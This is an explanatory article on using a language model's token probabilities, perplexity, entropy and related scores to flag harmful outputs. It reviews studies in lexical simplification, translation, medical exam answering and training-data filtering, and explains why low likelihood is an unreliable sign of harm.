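# Using a language model's output probabilities to flag harmful text, and the limits of likelihood-based filtering

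## What a language model's output probabilities are

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats. Because the model already computes these probabilities, using them takes almost no extra computation, so researchers have tried to use them to flag harmful text. The simplest method is to withhold any output whose probability falls below some limit. Other methods use how evenly the model spreads its probability as it writes, the chance that it would have refused, or the chance that a half-written reply will turn out harmful. People call all of these "the model's probability", but they are different quantities, and a result for one may not hold for another.

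### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and these probabilities sum to 1. They depend heavily on the preceding text. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, fed a Google model the words "The best thing about living in Toronto is the" one at a time. The most likely continuations were generic after "The" alone, but included "diversity" and "food" after the whole phrase.

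Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability. It is zero or negative, and closer to zero means more likely. In Dong's example, a model has to label a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" gets a log-probability of -0.0214 (97.9%), "Positive" -4.8219 (0.8%) and "Negative" -5.6293 (0.4%). These percentages are the chances that the model will write each word, which may differ from the chances that each label is right.

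The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Products of many small numbers soon become too tiny to handle, so it is easier to add logarithms. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the sequence score is

S = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

The per-token average is S / n, and perplexity turns that average back into an ordinary number:

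perplexity = exp(−S / n)

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, each token was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among four equally likely options.

A word of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a sequence score of -0.69 − 1.61 = -2.30, an average of -1.15 per token and a perplexity of 3.16. A passage of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a sequence score of 20 × -0.223 = -4.46 and a perplexity of 1.25. The passage is less likely than the word (about 1% against 10%), but its tokens are much more predictable on average. A filter that rejects low sequence scores would therefore reject the passage first, while one that rejects high perplexity would reject the word first.

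The sequence score and perplexity each have a bias. Every added token lowers the sequence score or leaves it unchanged, so long texts look suspect merely for being long. Averaging over tokens removes this effect but can hide a single very unlikely token. For example, if nineteen tokens each have probability 0.99 and one has probability 0.001, the perplexity is only 1.43.

Both measures concern the tokens that ended up in the text. Entropy concerns the whole range of tokens that might have come next at a single step:

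H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t), summed over every token t in the vocabulary

If four tokens have probability 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. A cruder measure of how spread out the probabilities are is the highest probability the model gives any token at that step, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. The highest probability at the first token of a response is called the first-token confidence.

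These formulas also apply to text the model did not write. Anyone can run a sentence by a person or another model through a language model and read off the probability of each token.

### Temperature and the choice of a token

A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is chosen about one time in five. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text overall. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the most probable continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the most probable after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A, for a total probability of 0.30, although starting with B would give 0.36.

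Temperature, written T, controls how adventurous sampling is. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the probabilities follow from

p(t) = exp(z(t) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), with the sum running over every token j

At a temperature of T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at T = 0.5, and 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

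A filter threshold chosen for probabilities at one temperature does not carry over to another. Sampling can also produce a low score by chance, since the chosen token may not be among the top candidates, according to Google Cloud's reference documentation. Replies to the same prompt can therefore score high on one run and low on the next.

### Turning a score into a filter

A threshold filter compares each output's score with a fixed limit and flags every output on one side of it. The invented example below lists eight outputs, four of them harmful, in order of sequence score. The last column gives a stated risk, which the filter's designer set at 25% for scores above -2 and 75% for scores below -2.

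| Output | Sequence score | Harmful? | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.3 | no | 25% |
| B | -0.8 | no | 25% |
| C | -1.2 | yes | 25% |
| D | -1.7 | no | 25% |
| E | -2.4 | yes | 75% |
| F | -3.0 | no | 75% |
| G | -3.9 | yes | 75% |
| H | -5.1 | yes | 75% |

With the limit at -2, the filter flags E, F, G and H. It catches three of the four harmful outputs, so its true positive rate is 75%. It also wrongly flags one of the four harmless outputs, so its false positive rate is 25%. Raising the limit to -1 catches all the harmful outputs but increases the false positive rate to 50%. Lowering it to -3.5 eliminates false positives but misses half of the harmful outputs.

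Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to judge the score without choosing a limit. Here, it is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful output has a lower score than a randomly drawn harmless one. This is true of thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs in the table, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that harmful outputs usually score higher than harmless ones, which makes them look safer.

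The AUC depends only on how the outputs are ranked. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The stated risks in the table are perfectly calibrated, because one of the four outputs at 25% is harmful and three of the four at 75% are. If the designer had written 1% and 2% instead, a filter could still flag the same outputs, but the percentages would greatly understate the risk.

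*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that stops dangerous replies early, uses two common measures of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated risk and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. (*ProbGuard* uses an estimated risk in place of the outcome.) The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated and actual risk across ten bands of predictions, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. For the table, the Brier score is 0.19 and the ECE is zero. If the stated risks were 1% and 2% instead, both would rise to nearly 0.5.

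### Two senses of harm

The word "harmful" is ambiguous, both in the column headed "Harmful?" and throughout the research. One kind of harm is the harmful error, an output that hurts readers by being wrong or misleading. In *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification*, Hayakawa, Bott and Saggion (2025) had small models replace difficult words with easier ones. In one example, a model changed "editing" to "writing" in a sentence about "editing styles". The result is fluent and simple, but it tells the reader something that the original did not. Readers who rely on the simplified version because the original is too hard cannot easily notice the error.

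The other kind is dangerous content, which is harmful because of what it helps someone do or what it expresses. Clear, correct instructions for making a poison are one example, and their accuracy makes them more harmful.

Probability could plausibly help flag harmful errors, because a model that lacks a good answer may spread its probability over many options, so that whatever it writes gets a low score. This reasoning doesn't apply to dangerous content, since a model can give a dangerous fact as high a probability as a harmless one. Filtering dangerous replies also leaves the user with a refusal or nothing, which is a real loss if the flag was a mistake, whereas a filter that rejects a replacement word can keep the original.

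### Four quantities under one name

The first of the four is the probability of the output itself, expressed as a sequence score or a perplexity. Small choices in the computation can change the result. For example, Hayakawa and colleagues score a replacement word by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the token that marks the word's end. Without that last token, the score of a short word that also begins a longer one would include the longer word's probability.

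A second quantity, measured by first-token confidence or entropy, is how concentrated the model's predictions are on the most likely next tokens at one point in the text. It doesn't depend on which token the program then picks, so the program can sample a very unlikely token even when the model's confidence was high.

Another measure is the refusal probability, the chance that the model would decline a given prompt. The verdict probability is the probability a model assigns to a judgement about a text, such as the word "unsafe" in reply to a question about it. Guard models, which exist to classify prompts and responses, produce such verdicts. Dong's restaurant example has the same form, with "Neutral" in place of "unsafe".

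The fourth, continuation risk, is the probability that a response, continued from its present state, ends up harmful. Huang and colleagues define it at step k as

Cₖ = P(J(R) = 1 | x, Sₖ)

where x is the prompt, Sₖ is the state of the reply after k tokens, R is the full response that eventually results, and J is a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. This number does not appear anywhere in the model's output. Someone has to estimate it, for instance by letting the model finish the same opening many times and counting the unsafe endings.

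The four measures can lead to different conclusions about a single reply. For example, a model asked to help with a burglary might open with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.03 for a refusal. After ten tokens, harmful continuations have a total probability of 0.6. The finished text has a sequence score of -200, mostly because it is long. When the model is then asked whether the text is safe, it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9. A filter based on first-token confidence would pass this reply, while one based on the model's verdict would block it.

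### Who can read the numbers

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone who runs one on their own hardware can read all of its probabilities. Hayakawa and colleagues used two open-weight models small enough for a phone or tablet, partly so that sensitive text would not have to leave the device. Huang and colleagues used three larger ones and kept the fifty most likely tokens at each step.

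Outsiders can get output probabilities from the leading commercial models only if the provider's programming interface returns them, and providers have been restricting this access. OpenAI's interface still lets developers request the log-probability of each token in a reply, along with the most likely alternatives, as described in *Create a model response*. However, many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove log-probability requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so their log-probabilities are unavailable. Access to earlier models was inconsistent in practice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability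 but produced a server error on any request for two or more alternatives.

Google promoted log-probabilities to developers but has since withdrawn them from some newer Gemini models. In July 2025 Dong presented them as a new feature, with up to twenty alternatives per token, and demonstrated it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had abruptly stopped returning them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, got a similar answer about Google's newer interface, which has no fields for them. Forum replies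 are weaker evidence than documentation, but the error messages that users posted are consistent with them. Google Cloud's migration guide for Gemini 4 tells developers to drop temperature and other sampling settings but doesn't mention log-probabilities, so it is less clear whether that model returns them.

Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores any request for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty. Because no error message appears, a developer who moved a probability filter from OpenAI to Anthropic might not notice that it had stopped working.

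Even full access would leave a difficulty with reasoning models. The probability of an answer is an average over all the workings that could lead to it:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(working | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, working)

When a model writes out its working before giving an answer, the log-probability of the final answer measures only how likely that answer is given that particular working. Suppose a model is equally likely to write working that leads to "safe" or to "unsafe", and then states the matching verdict with probability 0.99. The reported probability is 0.99, but the true probability of each verdict is 0.5.

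Someone without access to log-probabilities can still estimate some of these quantities by asking the same question many times and counting refusals, verdicts or harmful endings. The standard error of such an estimate is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of runs. With sixteen runs, the standard error is about 12 percentage points for a probability near one half, and a hundred runs will usually miss an event that happens once in a thousand. The counts also depend on the provider's sampling settings. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any temperature a developer sets, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

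Sampling replies and counting how often each appears doesn't work for estimating the sequence score of a long reply, because the same reply will almost never come up twice. Researchers usually run the text through an open-weight model instead and use that model's probabilities, which may differ a good deal from those of the model that wrote the text.

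## When a low output probability marks a harmful error

Replacing a hard word with an easier one is a nearly ideal task for a probability filter. The output is one word, so differences in length distort its sequence score less than they would for a paragraph, and wrongly rejecting a replacement does little harm. Hayakawa and colleagues tried such a filter on small models. In Spanish it removed about half of one model's harmful errors with almost no loss of useful replacements, but in German it also removed more than half of the same model's useful replacements.

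### The simplification study

In lexical simplification, a system receives a sentence and one target word in it, and returns a simpler word that should keep the sentence's meaning. The intended readers include people with dyslexia or intellectual disabilities. Earlier research had found that poor simplifications can slow these readers down and reduce their comprehension, so Hayakawa and colleagues treated a bad replacement as worse than none.

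The researchers used two models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, each in two versions. The few-shot version had five worked examples in its prompt and no extra training. The fine-tuned version was trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is called knowledge distillation. For each language, the teacher generated replacements for 60,000 words in Wikipedia sentences. The researchers trained the small models on the 30,000 replacements that the teacher had given the highest probability.

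The tests covered English, Spanish, Catalan, German and Japanese, with 100 hand-checked items per language. A replacement counted as beneficial if it matched a word people had suggested for the same sentence, or if the study's annotator found nothing wrong with it. It counted as harmful if the annotator gave it at least one of four tags: grammar error, change of meaning, more difficult, or gibberish. For example, the annotators' guide accepts "innovative" as a replacement for "ingenious" but rejects "adroit" and "anonymous". Outputs that repeated the target word counted as unchanged.

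The filter keeps the original word whenever a replacement's sequence score falls below a threshold. Hayakawa and colleagues judged the filter by two measures. The first is the AUC for separating harmful replacements from beneficial ones, which leaves out unchanged outputs. For the second, more practical measure, they raised the threshold until harmful replacements made up only 10% of all items, then counted the items that still had a beneficial replacement.

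### What the filter removed and what it cost

The last three columns of this table describe the fine-tuned models, as percentages of all 100 items.

| Language and model | AUC, few-shot | AUC, fine-tuned | Harmful, unfiltered | Beneficial, unfiltered | Beneficial once harm is cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen | 0.679 | 0.707 | 27% | 63% | 46% |
| English, Llama | 0.510 | 0.797 | 20% | 61% | 54% |
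| Spanish, Qwen | 0.737 | 0.850 | 19% | 63% | 61% |
| Spanish, Llama | 0.907 | 0.804 | 21% | 56% | 50% |
| Catalan, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.904 | 49% | 38% | 34% |
| Catalan, Llama | 0.614 | 0.813 | 42% | 46% | 36% |
| German, Qwen | 0.841 | 0.721 | 51% | 38% | 16% |
| German, Llama | 0.730 | 0.737 | 55% | 35% | 16% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.807 | 0.799 | 73% | 21% | 13% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.745 | 0.845 | 67% | 28% | 19% |

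In Spanish, filtering reduced fine-tuned Qwen's harmful replacements from 19% to 10%, while its beneficial replacements fell only from 63% to 61%. In German, the same model's beneficial replacements fell from 38% to 16%. The gap comes partly from a weaker signal in German and partly from how much harm the filter had to remove. Fine-tuned Llama in Japanese had almost the same AUC as fine-tuned Qwen in Spanish but lost a third of its beneficial replacements, because the filter had to bring harm down from 67% rather than 19%.

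The 10% limit is also looser than it sounds, because it is a share of all items, including those where the text stays the same. Of the replacements that get through to readers, about one in seven is harmful for fine-tuned Qwen in Spanish (10 out of 71), and 38% are harmful in German (10 out of 26). The German share seems far too high for readers who cannot easily spot the mistakes. The true shares may be slightly higher, because the researchers picked each threshold using the same outputs they used to measure its effect.

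Few-shot Llama in English had an AUC of 0.510, which is hardly better than guessing. Its twelve gibberish outputs had an average score of -1.604, above the average of -1.807 for all its outputs, so a filter would have tended to let the gibberish through.

### Why fine-tuning may sharpen the signal

Fine-tuning raised the AUC in seven of the ten combinations of language and model. Qwen in Catalan is the cleanest comparison because its few-shot and fine-tuned versions started with similar amounts of benefit and harm. With harm cut to 10%, the few-shot version kept 18 of its 34 points of benefit, and the fine-tuned version kept 34 of its 38.

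Hayakawa and colleagues did not test why this happens, but two explanations are plausible. The first is that a few-shot model has to infer the task from five examples, so a low score may reflect only uncertainty about what kind of answer is required. Training removes much of that uncertainty, so the score then depends more on the word itself. The second is that the small models learned only from replacements to which the teacher gave a high probability, and the teacher's probabilities seem to carry some information about quality. When the teacher wrongly changed "editing" to "writing", the score was at the 4th percentile, meaning that only about 4% of its outputs scored lower. Few-shot Qwen made the same mistake at the 92nd percentile. After fine-tuning, Qwen suggested "proofreading", which the annotator tagged as more difficult, but at the 3rd percentile, where a filter would easily catch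 it. Training another model on the teacher's unfiltered suggestions would help to separate the two explanations.

Fine-tuning lowered the AUC for Llama in Spanish (0.907 to 0.804), Qwen in German (0.841 to 0.721) and Qwen in Japanese (0.807 to 0.799). The Spanish figure of 0.907 is uncertain because few-shot Llama repeated the original word in most cases and produced only 9 beneficial and 12 harmful replacements. A common approximation gives it a standard error of about 0.07. The German drop of 0.12 also has a standard error of about 0.07, if the two sets of outputs are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. Even so, fine-tuning raised Qwen's harmful outputs in German from 38% to 51% and lowered the benefit left after filtering from 34% to 16%.

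### Harmful replacements with high scores

The most worrying example is a Spanish sentence warning that someone who regularly has a negative cash flow has a budget that is "desequilibrado" (unbalanced). Both versions of Llama replaced this word with "equilibrado" (balanced), which reverses the warning. The fine-tuned model's score for this replacement was at the 77th percentile, so a threshold high enough to block it would also block more than three quarters of the model's other outputs. The teacher suggested a good replacement, "desbalanceado", but its score was only at the 5th percentile, so even a lenient filter on the teacher's outputs would probably have rejected it.

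Grammar errors were a more systematic problem. For fine-tuned Llama in Japanese, the average scores were:

- -2.992 for grammar errors
- -3.762 for changes of meaning
- -4.457 for gibberish

These correspond to typical probabilities of about 5%, 2.3% and 1.2%. The average for all outputs was -3.360, so the grammar errors looked safer than the model's average output. In one case, fine-tuned Qwen chose the right Japanese verb for "use" but left off its ending, and the result scored at the 76th percentile. The same pattern appeared in German. The pattern was much weaker in the teacher, whose Japanese grammar errors scored below its average, which suggests that larger models may be better at detecting when a word has the wrong form.

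The filter seems better at catching nonsense. In German, fine-tuned Llama replaced a word meaning "elementary" with "grundstehender", apparently an invented word, and the output scored at the 9th percentile.

All of these results depend on the judgement of one annotator per language, and the Catalan annotator was an advanced speaker rather than a native one. Without a second opinion, there is no way to know how often another person would have disagreed, and annotators do disagree about such things. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, compared error detectors against several sets of human labels and warned of the "brittleness of single-annotator evaluation practices". The annotators also judged harm by reading the replacements, not by testing whether readers with disabilities misunderstood them.

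### An earlier success in machine translation

Translation researchers had already found that low probability could expose serious errors. Translation systems sometimes hallucinate, producing text unrelated to the original. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence complaining about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm, which a system translated as a description of a centrally located hotel.

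Guerreiro and colleagues trained a small German-to-English model and ran it on about 1.3 million sentences it had not seen in training. They applied several hallucination detectors and had professional translators label 3,415 of the most suspicious translations. Only 294 were hallucinations, and 60% were correct. Among the detectors that did not need a human translation for comparison, the model's own average log-probability per token worked best. It performed about as well as COMET, an automatic quality measure that does need one.

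They also found that replacing a flagged translation works better than deleting it. For each of 200 flagged translations, they generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, then used a separate quality model to pick the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. False alarms did little damage because nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct.

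The comparison used one language pair and a model that is small and old by today's standards. It also leaves out any hallucination that all the detectors missed, because the translators labelled only translations that at least one detector had flagged.

### Newer translation systems make subtler errors

Large language models tend to make different mistakes. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe errors they encountered at Language Weaver, a translation company. Some are short additions that are hard to notice because they fit the context so well. In one case, the source mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" and the Dutch translation specified that the programme was North Korea's. Vasileva and Sim did not test log-probabilities on these errors, but a model might give a high probability to such plausible additions.

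In direct tests on large language models, low token probability has been a weak sign of error. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether wrong tokens had lower probabilities in translations from English into five languages by Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, using errors marked by human annotators. The average AUC was about 0.60 for Aya23 and 0.59 for Llama. Token probability also got an F1 of 0.12 for both models, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 for random flagging. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most errors and raises few false alarms.

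In one of their examples, a model translated an archaic English sentence about ploughing fields into Russian as "my fields are irrigated". The wrong verb consists of four tokens, with probabilities of 0.174, 0.93, 0.914 and 0.894. Only the first looks at all suspicious, because once the model has begun the wrong word, the rest is easy to predict. The first word of the sentence was correct but had a probability of only 0.086, so any threshold high enough to flag the error would have flagged that word too.

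A correct word can get a low probability because there are several good ways to continue. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, proposed a correction. Their method sorts the possible next tokens by probability and finds the last sharp drop. If the chosen token is above the drop, its score is the combined probability of all the tokens above the drop. Suppose a comma, "like" and "such" have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, and the next candidate has 0.02. Whichever of the three the model chooses, the corrected score is 0.90. Across translation, summarisation and question answering, the correction raised the average correlation with output quality from 0.085 for the ordinary sequence probability to 0.293. This is a large improvement but still a weak signal, since 1 would be perfect agreement.

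Training a separate detector is another option. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) created artificial errors in Sinhala-to-English translations by methods such as swapping names, changing numbers and replacing words with their opposites. A detector trained on such errors had an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for the sequence score. When they tuned a weighted combination of the detector, the sequence score and a measure of similarity in meaning, the sequence score received a weight of zero.

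That comparison favours the detector, which was tested on the same kinds of artificial errors it had learned from. Guerreiro and colleagues had found that a detector trained on artificial errors was one of the worst at finding real hallucinations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran their detector on real translations from eight systems. For the strongest systems, its flags were only weakly related to low sequence scores. They took this as a sign that the remaining errors were mostly ones to which the systems had given high probability. This may be right, but nobody checked those translations by hand, and false alarms from the detector would produce the same pattern.

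It is also possible to train the translation model so that its probabilities track quality. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, generated k translations of each sentence and had an outside quality model grade them. They then trained the translation model to minimise

L = −(1/k) Σ [(zᵢ − μ_z) / σ_z] × [(qᵢ − μ_q) / σ_q]

where zᵢ is the log-probability of translation i, qᵢ is its grade, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity. The loss is lowest when the better translations are also the more probable ones. A second term in the training kept the model close to its best translations. With about 2,000 source sentences per language pair, the average log-probability became a strong guide to human ratings, and it beat some dedicated quality models. This supports the idea that training can sharpen the signal, as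 distillation seems to have done for simplification. However, the improvement relies on grades from another model, so it is not something that the original probabilities already contained.

### Summaries, image captions and medical questions

There is little evidence on summarisation. Dinh and Niehues tested three models on news summaries and found correlations between sequence probability and quality of 0.111, 0.139 and -0.006. Their correction raised the first two to 0.215 and 0.227 but left the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.004. They measured quality with BARTScore, which is based on the probability that another language model gives to the summary. The low correlations could therefore reflect flaws in BARTScore as well as in sequence probability, and they provide little evidence about whether a summary would mislead anyone.

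Errors generally seem harder to detect in longer outputs. *HalLoc* (2025) tests whether token log-probabilities reveal false statements by models that answer questions about images. Log-probabilities had an F1 score of 0.95 on short answers, the same as a trained detector. Their score fell to 0.47 on responses to instructions and 0.17 on captions, while the trained detector scored 0.91 and 0.71. F1 depends on how common errors are, so scores are not strictly comparable across tasks, but this is less likely to explain the widening gap between the two methods.

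Medical exams give the most encouraging results outside simplification. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. They used the probability of the chosen letter to predict whether each answer was right. The AUC ranged from about 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, and the predictions were generally better for more accurate models. Asking the models to rate their own confidence worked much worse, with AUCs between about 0.5 and 0.7.

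The best threshold for GPT-4o was so high that it rounds to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time, and answers below it were right 66% of the time. The threshold could help decide which answers a doctor should check, but a filter that deleted everything below it would mostly delete correct answers. Each exam answer is also a single letter, so different wordings don't compete for probability. In a written reply to a patient, a model could phrase the same correct advice in many ways, so a low probability would be much harder to interpret.

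## Why unlikely does not mean harmful

Low probability helped to expose some harmful errors in simplification, translation and exam answers. Using it as a general alarm for harmful text relies on three premises:

- Harmful outputs get lower probabilities than acceptable ones.
- The gap survives changes of topic, length and wording.
- The gap is wide enough to use at a tolerable cost.

All three roughly held when Hayakawa and colleagues filtered Spanish replacement words from a fine-tuned Qwen model. Each can fail in other settings, and one failure is enough to make the filter useless or counterproductive.

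### Common harms and rare harmless text

A language model learns to predict what people write. People constantly repeat some harmful things and say many harmless things in new ways.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | A familiar stereotype; the myth that antibiotics cure colds; a memorised home address | "Thank you for your email" |
| **Unlikely** | An invented word in a simplified text; a garbled dose | A rare surname; unusual computer code; a sentence in dialect; an original metaphor |

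A filter that rejects unlikely text correctly passes "Thank you for your email" and blocks the garbled dose, but it wrongly passes the stereotype and blocks the metaphor. Like the stereotype, the Spanish replacement that turned an unbalanced budget into a balanced one is harmful but likely, so the filter would pass it too.

Likelihood-based filtering can work especially badly on private data. Suppose a model has memorised someone's ten-digit phone number and gives each digit a probability of 0.99. The number's sequence score is -0.10, so the filter would release it. If the model instead makes up ten digits at random, each has a probability of 0.1, and the filter would block the made-up number because its score is -23.03.

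Much of the evidence about harmless rare text comes from preparing training data. Some developers score web pages with a small model trained on Wikipedia and discard pages with high perplexity. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) applied such a filter and nine others to pages from 10.3 million websites. They grouped the sites by topic and found a correlation of 0.860 between the perplexity scores and those of a program that detects English. Pages with low English scores often listed product names and specifications. The perplexity filter probably penalises such lists too, although they are harmless and written in English.

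Whether text counts as unusual also depends on the rest of the collection. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) mixed Chinese Wikipedia text into an English corpus and filtered it by token frequency, a stand-in for perplexity that takes less computation. When the Chinese text was only 1% as large as the English, the filter classed nearly all of it as noise. Once the share passed about 20%, the filter began to treat Chinese as ordinary language. Token frequency is only a rough substitute for perplexity, though. When each method removed 10%, they agreed on only about half of the pages they rejected.

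Perplexity filters may also remove text because it is written in a dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Only some of the 16 filters use perplexity, so this is limited evidence against it. The study also relied on an automatic classifier to identify the dialect. When speakers of African American Language checked texts from another web collection that the classifier had rated at 80% or more, they found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some filters may have been rejecting lists rather than dialect.

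*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measures how detoxification, which makes a model less likely to write abuse, changes the model's perplexity on tweets. Perplexity rose on toxic tweets, but also on harmless ones. With one method, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". It also rose disproportionately on African American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. A filter built on the detoxified model would therefore catch more abuse, but its false alarms would mainly affect people who were already frequent targets of abuse.

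These studies scored text written by people. A model's own outputs seldom include text to which it assigns a low probability. Suppose that, for a question, one popular falsehood has a probability of 0.3 and a hundred obscure ones have 0.0001 each. The popular falsehood makes up 97% of the false answers that users see (0.30 out of 0.31), and a filter on low scores can catch only the remaining 3%. Scoring a model's own outputs also reduces false alarms, since a model rarely writes in dialect unless someone asks. The argument is weaker for long replies, because every exact wording is improbable and the risk may be spread over a huge number of wordings.

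### The same meaning in different words

Even where harmful outputs score lower on average, the difference can disappear when the length or wording changes. Averaging the log-probability over tokens is the usual correction for length, but it doesn't always help. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the best score. Switching from the total log-probability to the average raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 67.0% on easy science questions and from 47.2% to 25.4% on a test of sorting questions by type.

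Wording causes a separate problem, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. Probabilities must sum to 1, so giving more probability to one wording leaves less for others that mean the same thing. In one example, the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", the correct option, so "puddle" can get a higher score.

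The effect can be large. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 assigned a log-probability of about -16 to "it was 3 AM" and about -20 to "it was 3:30AM". The first wording was therefore about 55 times as likely, although both explain the closure equally well. When Holtzman and colleagues instead measured the probability of the statement that the bar had closed, given each explanation, the log-probability was about -12 in both cases.

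Their correction divides the answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.005 after "the answer is:", while "whirlpool bath" has 0.002 and 0.00002. "Puddle" has the higher probability after the question, but dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives 2 for "puddle" and 100 for "whirlpool bath", so the corrected score ranks "whirlpool bath" first. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this correction raised GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%, compared with 43.8% for averaging over tokens. With the largest GPT-3, it was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets tested.

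However, competition from synonyms doesn't always change the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition as the total probability that goes to synonyms of the options rather than to the options themselves. Synonyms cannot change which option wins if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two have 0.50 and 0.20 and all the unlisted strings total 0.25, the first option stays ahead, because adding the full 0.25 to the second would bring it only to 0.45.

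That reassurance is of little use to a threshold filter, which compares each output with a fixed limit rather than with other possible outputs. For example, a model might give a correct safety warning in twenty wordings, each with a probability of 0.045, and a dangerous falsehood in one stock phrase with a probability of 0.10. The correct meaning has a total probability of 0.90, but a filter that blocks outputs with probabilities below 0.05 would block every version of the warning and let the falsehood through.

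Grouping the answers by meaning solves this particular problem. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They sampled several answers to a question, used a language model to group answers that imply one another, and computed the entropy over the groups instead of the wordings. They call the result semantic entropy. In the example above, the entropy is 3.02 over the 21 wordings, which suggests great uncertainty, but only 0.33 over the two meanings.

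Semantic entropy is good at detecting answers that a model makes up arbitrarily, because these change from one sample to the next. But it is zero if the model repeats the same myth every time, or the same correct instructions for making a poison. The method also requires several answers to each question, so it takes far more compute than reading off a probability.

### How post-training changes the numbers

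After learning to predict text, chatbots go through post-training, in which developers reward the kinds of replies they want. Their output probabilities then depend on both what people tend to write and what the developers rewarded. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early example. Before post-training, the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often they were right. Afterwards, the match was clearly worse.

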